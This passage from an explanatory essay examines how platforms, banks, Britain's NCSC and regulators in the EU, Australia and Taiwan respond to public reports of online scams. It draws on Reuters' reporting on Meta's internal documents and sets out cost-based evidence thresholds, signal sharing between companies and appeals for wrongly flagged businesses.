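| Police | The people responsible, and any money they can seize | Evidence that would hold up in court, usually with a victim's statement |

These powers don't clearly cover every fraud. Since April 2024, registrars' contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, have required them to act on "actionable evidence" of phishing, malware and similar technical abuse. That requirement doesn't clearly cover a shop that takes money and sends nothing, so a registrar may decline to act on a well-documented report about one. If a telephone company blocks a number that a caller has faked, it could cut off an innocent subscriber.

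Banks can protect the most people because they can close the account that receives victims' money. But a stranger who reports an account number can't show that any money changed hands, and confidentiality rules usually prevent the bank from telling the stranger what it did.

The proof an organisation demands should depend on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that acting against an honest business does harm *C*, and leaving a fraud alone does harm *H*. If the chance of fraud is *p*, acting does less harm than waiting when

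*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If stopping an honest payment is as bad as letting a fraudulent one through, the bank should stop any payment with more than a 50% chance of being fraudulent. Holding a payment for a day is only a nuisance to an honest customer. If that is a tenth as bad as letting a fraudulent payment through, the bank should hold any payment with more than a 9% chance of being fraudulent. Permanently closing an account does more harm to an honest customer, so it needs stronger evidence.

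### What Meta did with reports

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents. In one from 2023, safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these, and the staff hoped to reduce that to 75%.

Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* omits that the figure of 100,000 reports was weekly, and refers to tens of thousands of neglected reports a year. If the weekly rate was typical, the annual total was about five million reports.

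The 96% applies to private messages, where the target's report may be the only one Meta gets. For advertisements, Meta used software to estimate how likely each advertiser was to be a fraudster, and banned only those rated at 95% or higher. By the formula above, that threshold is right if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent one. That ratio is hard to justify from the public's point of view, because a wrongly banned business can appeal, while people who have sent their savings abroad rarely get them back.

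The threshold makes more sense as a way to protect revenue. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was told not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Advertisers who looked suspicious but fell short of 95% paid higher prices in Meta's advertising auctions. Stone said this was meant to make them less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

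Reports from the public could in principle push an advertiser over the threshold. If the software estimates a 50% chance of fraud, one flag as informative as r/RealOrAI's (a likelihood ratio of 2.4) would raise it to 71%, and four independent flags would raise it to 97%. In practice, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some of the biggest spenders could accumulate more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

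A large number of reports didn't necessarily get a hacked account removed quickly either. A recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force lost control of her Facebook account in October 2024, and the hacker used it to advertise cryptocurrency investments to her friends. She told Reuters that dozens of people had reported the account, more than 100 times in all. The friends who reported it had no doubt it was a fraud, because she was telling them so herself. About a month later, a former army colleague told her he had invested C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues had lost money by the time Meta took the account offline.

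Meta could reject even a police report, because its policies didn't cover everything the police considered a scam. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest, according to an internal presentation, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included offers of 80% off designer fashion, fake concert tickets, and job advertisements from people falsely claiming to represent big technology companies. Meta may also reject volunteers' reports of such items, even when the volunteers are right about the fraud.

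#### Meta's reply

The documents projected that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a better one. He said that the documents presented a selective view, that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

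None of the replies Reuters quotes addresses the 96% figure. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because people who never got a response stopped reporting.

In a later post on X, Stone said that Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook*). User reports could therefore have prompted at most about 13 million of the removals. *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (GeekRadar, 2026) points out that people may have seen many of the other advertisements before Meta took them down. The 92% figure also excludes every scam that Meta left up, so it doesn't measure how often a valid report leads to removal.

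### What has changed at Meta since

Advertisers that Meta considers verified supplied 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 and about 70% by the end of 2025. Meta aims for 90% by the end of 2026. Because this target is a share of revenue rather than of accounts, Meta could meet it even if thousands of unverified fraudsters each spent a little before Meta caught them.

Meta's treatment of reports shows less sign of improvement. Between December 2025 and March 2026, consumer groups in 13 European countries sent Meta, TikTok and Google reports of 893 advertisements that they considered fraudulent. BEUC, the groups' European federation, states in *Consumer groups file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* (2026) that the platforms together removed 27% in response and rejected or ignored 52%.

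BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* found that Google removed 60% of the advertisements reported to it and TikTok 21%, though TikTok said another 37% had disappeared before it could review them. Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports it received. Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints* reports that Google and Meta rejected the consumer complaints against them, and that Google says it blocks over 99% of violating advertisements before they run.

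BEUC's results aren't directly comparable with the 96%, which covered messages that ordinary users reported. The consumer groups also decided for themselves which advertisements were fraudulent, so a few of the rejections may have been correct. But people who report scams professionally should do better than the average user, and most of their reports still didn't lead to removal.

Regulators have since intervened twice. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. People in the EU should be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). They will also be able to choose "fraud" from a list without writing a legal explanation, and Meta will stop suggesting that they consult a lawyer first. Meta has four months to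 make these changes, which should increase the number of reports. More reports will help only if Meta also acts on more of them.

Three days later, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken EU law by doing too little about scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta's tools for reporting these advertisements and its failure to detect fake accounts that post them in bulk. The Commission suggests letting people report many advertisements at once, which would suit volunteers who find a hundred versions of the same offer. It also recommends better training for the staff who review the advertisements.

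Meta rejects the finding and can still respond before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than $12 billion based on the 2025 revenue of over $200 billion reported in Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach* notes that actual fines under the same law have been much smaller, such as €120 million for X and €200 million for the online marketplace Temu. Fines that small would hardly change Meta's incentives, since one of the documents from 2024 estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk.

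### Britain's reporting services

In Britain, anyone can forward a suspicious email to the Suspicious Email Reporting Service, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, launched in April 2020. The NCSC analyses the email and can have the scammer's email address or website taken down. There is no vote, and a single useful report can be enough to lead to a removal.

| Totals since April 2020 | Reports | Scams removed | Web addresses removed | Reports per address |
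|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1 million | 3,485 sites | 10,200 | 98 |
| November 2025 | 48 million | 237,000 | 422,000 | 114 |
| June 2026 | 55.7 million | 250,000 | 443,000 | 126 |
| Autumn 2026 | 58 million | 256,000 | 454,800 | 128 |

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Suspicious Email Reporting Service* has the newest totals. Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026) gives the totals for June 2026, and Police Professional's *One million scam reports in just two months* gives the earliest.

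The British ratio of 0.4% (256,000 scams divided by 58 million reports) is not comparable with Meta's 4%. Meta's staff estimated the share of *valid* reports that got the right response, whereas thousands of the British reports may be about the same scam. If 1,000 people forward emails from two phishing campaigns and the NCSC shuts down both, the ratio is 0.2%, even though the NCSC has dealt with every scam reported to it.

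Many reports also give the NCSC nothing to remove. The email may be harmless, the site may already be offline, or the scammer may ask for a reply instead of linking to a site. The Isle of Man collects reported emails itself and passes them on to the NCSC. In September 2026 it received 163, found malicious links in 68% and classed 9% as phishing. The sample is small, and the Isle of Man doesn't explain how the two categories relate.

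The ratio can also overstate success, because it counts a removal the same whether it came before the first victim or after the last, and it leaves out scams that nobody reported. A real success rate would be the share of distinct malicious sites in the reports that went offline within a set time, such as an hour. Police Professional gives something close to this for the first two months, when 10% of the scams were gone within an hour of a report and 40% within a day.

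Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) claims a much better result for the past year, with more than half of phishing addresses gone within an hour. Netcraft carries out takedowns for the NCSC, so it has a reason to present its work favourably. It also finds threats by means other than public reports, so those reports can't account for all of its 1.2 million takedowns that year. Public reports led to the removal of only about 33,000 addresses in the ten months or so to autumn 2026.

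Those 33,000 removals came from about 10 million reports, or roughly 300 for each address removed, compared with 114 over the years before. The service may be getting more duplicates and harmless emails, or automated systems may be removing more sites before anyone reports them. Either explanation would fit the totals.

The equivalent for text messages is 7726, a free number people can forward suspicious texts to. The report goes to their phone company, which can trace where the text came from and block the sender. By September 2025, reports to 7726 had led to the removal of 34,000 scams across 84,000 web addresses, according to Neighbourhood Alert, a British community messaging service. Blocking the sender also helps when the text contains no link, as with "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone" messages that try to start a conversation.

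Neither service could have helped the Canadian recruiter, because the fraud took place on Facebook. The NCSC can have a criminal's website taken down, but only Meta can close a Facebook account.

### What the law attaches to a notice

Several governments have tried to make it more expensive to ignore a report.

| Law | What a notice can lead to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform must process it, and may lose its protection from liability if it ignores clear evidence of illegality | In force |
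| EU payment services regulation | A platform that left a reported scam online would have to compensate a bank that refunded the victim | Lawmakers agreed on the content in November 2025, but these duties do not apply yet |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Companies must take reasonable steps to disrupt a suspected scam, with fines that can exceed A$50 million | Law since February 2025, but binding on an industry only after a minister designates it |
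| Taiwan's anti-fraud law | Regulators can fine platforms for scam advertisements and expect a response to reports within 24 hours | In force since 2024 |

Under the Digital Services Act, anyone, including an unpaid volunteer, can send a platform a notice. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. Platforms must deal with notices from *trusted flaggers* first, but don't have to agree with them. A national regulator grants this status to organisations with relevant expertise, independence from the platforms and a record of careful work. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on their notices and can lose the status if too many are inaccurate.

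A volunteer association could therefore qualify, but an individual could not. A forum such as r/RealOrAI could qualify only if its members set up an organisation to take responsibility for the notices. In practice, the work suits bodies with paid staff. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, became a trusted flagger in June 2025 and can report fraudulent offers as well as unsafe products. In Austria, researcher Valentine Auer and three colleagues at a Vienna institute search the large platforms for illegal content, including investment scams, according to Investigate Europe's *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law*. Volunteers without trusted flagger status could send their findings to such a team, although four people can handle only a limited number.

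Auer's team uses Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Meta's platforms. When Japanese regulators were using the library to judge how many scam advertisements Meta ran, Meta's staff repeated the regulators' likely searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone told Reuters that this also removed the advertisements from Meta's platforms. That benefits users, but searches of the library will then find fewer scams than an ordinary user is likely to meet, so volunteers who rely on it may underestimate the problem.

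The payment services regulation would give notices a direct financial value. If a volunteer had reported an advertisement a week before someone lost money to it, the victim's bank could use that notice to show that the platform knew about it. An internal Meta analysis estimated that liability for scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion. That is more than the roughly $7 billion a year Meta was earning from the scam advertisements it considered riskiest. The fines it expected, at most $1 billion, were well below those earnings.

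Australia's law sets a lower standard of proof than Meta's 95% threshold. A company must act once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam, and a well-documented volunteer report could provide those grounds. Companies also have less reason to wait, because the law protects them from civil claims for up to 28 days if they block something in good faith and proportionately while they investigate. At the end of 2025, the government planned to apply the framework first to banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms, with detailed codes for each industry coming later.

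#### Results in Taiwan

Taiwan offers the best evidence that penalties work, though estimates of how well they work vary. Regulators told Meta to verify every advertiser and said it would be fined $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified one. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. In 2025 it paid about $590,000 for four violations.

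Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% in a year and impersonations by 94%. Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by at most 29%. The results may differ partly because the ministry's figures cover more than verification. Taiwan also scans Meta's advertisements with its own AI system and runs a portal where citizens can report them.

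Some of the harm moved abroad. When Meta's software couldn't show an unverified advertiser's advertisements in Taiwan, it showed them more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. A report from a Taiwanese volunteer may therefore protect people in Taiwan while the same advertisement reaches more people in Thailand or Canada.

### Sharing signals between companies

A victim usually reports a fraud to one company, but others may hold the information needed to stop it. For example, the bank knows which account received the money, and the platform that ran the advertisement knows who paid for it. Companies can share this kind of information by exchanging *signals*, which are web addresses, phone numbers, account numbers or cryptocurrency addresses that one of them has connected with fraud.

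Some exchanges already exist. Google and two non-profit groups announced the Global Signal Exchange in 2024, and Google contributed more than 100,000 web addresses of dishonest shops during its pilot. Meta runs a scheme in which banks send it details of frauds that began on its platforms. In an early British trial, information from two banks helped Meta remove about 20,000 accounts that belonged to a network selling fake concert tickets. Banks can combine complaints from separate customers to expose more accounts than a single complaint would.

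These exchanges are mainly for organisations, so volunteers have to report what they find through a member. A forum could make that easier by asking people to enter the web address, phone number and payment details in separate boxes, so that other companies' software can search them.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a volunteer wrongly reports an honest shop to one platform, the shop may lose an advertisement. If the platform passes the error on, the shop could also lose its website and bank account, and each company might take the others' actions as confirmation. A signal should therefore show who first made the accusation and on what evidence, so that companies can distinguish repetitions of one report from independent reports.

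### Whether proven volunteers should go first

When a platform can't review every report, it could start with those from people whose earlier reports were right. On PhishTank in 2007, voters rejected 1.2% of submissions from the most active users and 44% of those from people who submitted only one. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reports a day, including 1,000 from proven reporters, and can review only 1,000. If the proven reporters are as accurate as PhishTank's most active users, and everyone else is as accurate as its one-time submitters, reviewing 1,000 reports at random would turn up about 600 valid ones, compared with 988 if the platform reviewed only those from proven reporters.

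However, nobody would read the other 9,000 reports. Many would come from victims, who may be the only people who have seen the messages. Proven reporters mostly look at public material, which automated detectors can also check. If the platform reserved 200 of its 1,000 reviews for a random selection of the other reports, it would still handle about 900 valid reports. It could also move a person's first report up the queue if they say money is about to leave their account.

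A volunteer's track record is reliable only if the platform judged their reports correctly. If a platform wrongly rejected or ignored 96% of valid reports, as Meta did in 2023, a volunteer who was always right would appear to be right 4% of the time. Independent reviewers would have to check a sample of the rejected reports before a platform could rank volunteers fairly. Fraudsters also have a reason to buy or take over accounts with good records, because they could use them to report competitors. Platforms therefore need to keep checking some reports from trusted volunteers.

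### Appeals for people wrongly flagged

When a platform removes a post or advertisement, EU law gives the person who posted it the right to an explanation and at least six months to complain. The platform can't let software alone decide the complaint. An independent dispute body can review the case afterwards, but its decision isn't binding. Volunteers have the same right to complain when a platform rejects their notice. Under Meta's new commitments, people who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. A falsely accused shop could attach its company registration, a supplier's invoice and proof of delivery.

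Outside the platforms, appeals are less uniform. Website owners can usually ask a browser blocklist for a new review once they have fixed or explained the problem. Registrars each have their own procedures. A bank that suspects money laundering may not be allowed to tell a customer why it froze their account, so the customer can't easily answer the accusation. A business whose details have spread through a signal exchange may have to convince several companies separately, unless the exchange also sends out corrections.

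A slow appeal can ruin an honest business even if the business wins. Temporary measures reduce this risk and let companies act on weaker evidence. Suppose that 10,000 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being fraudulent. Under Meta's 95% rule, none of them would be banned. Banning them all would stop about 8,000 fraudsters but also remove about 2,000 honest businesses. If the platform paused their advertisements for two days and asked for proof of identity, most of the honest businesses could return quickly.

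That check has to involve more than an uploaded document. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business found that fraudsters were using AI to make fake documents in case Meta asked for verification. A reviewer who looks up the business in an official register, or calls a number listed there, doesn't have to judge whether the documents are genuine.
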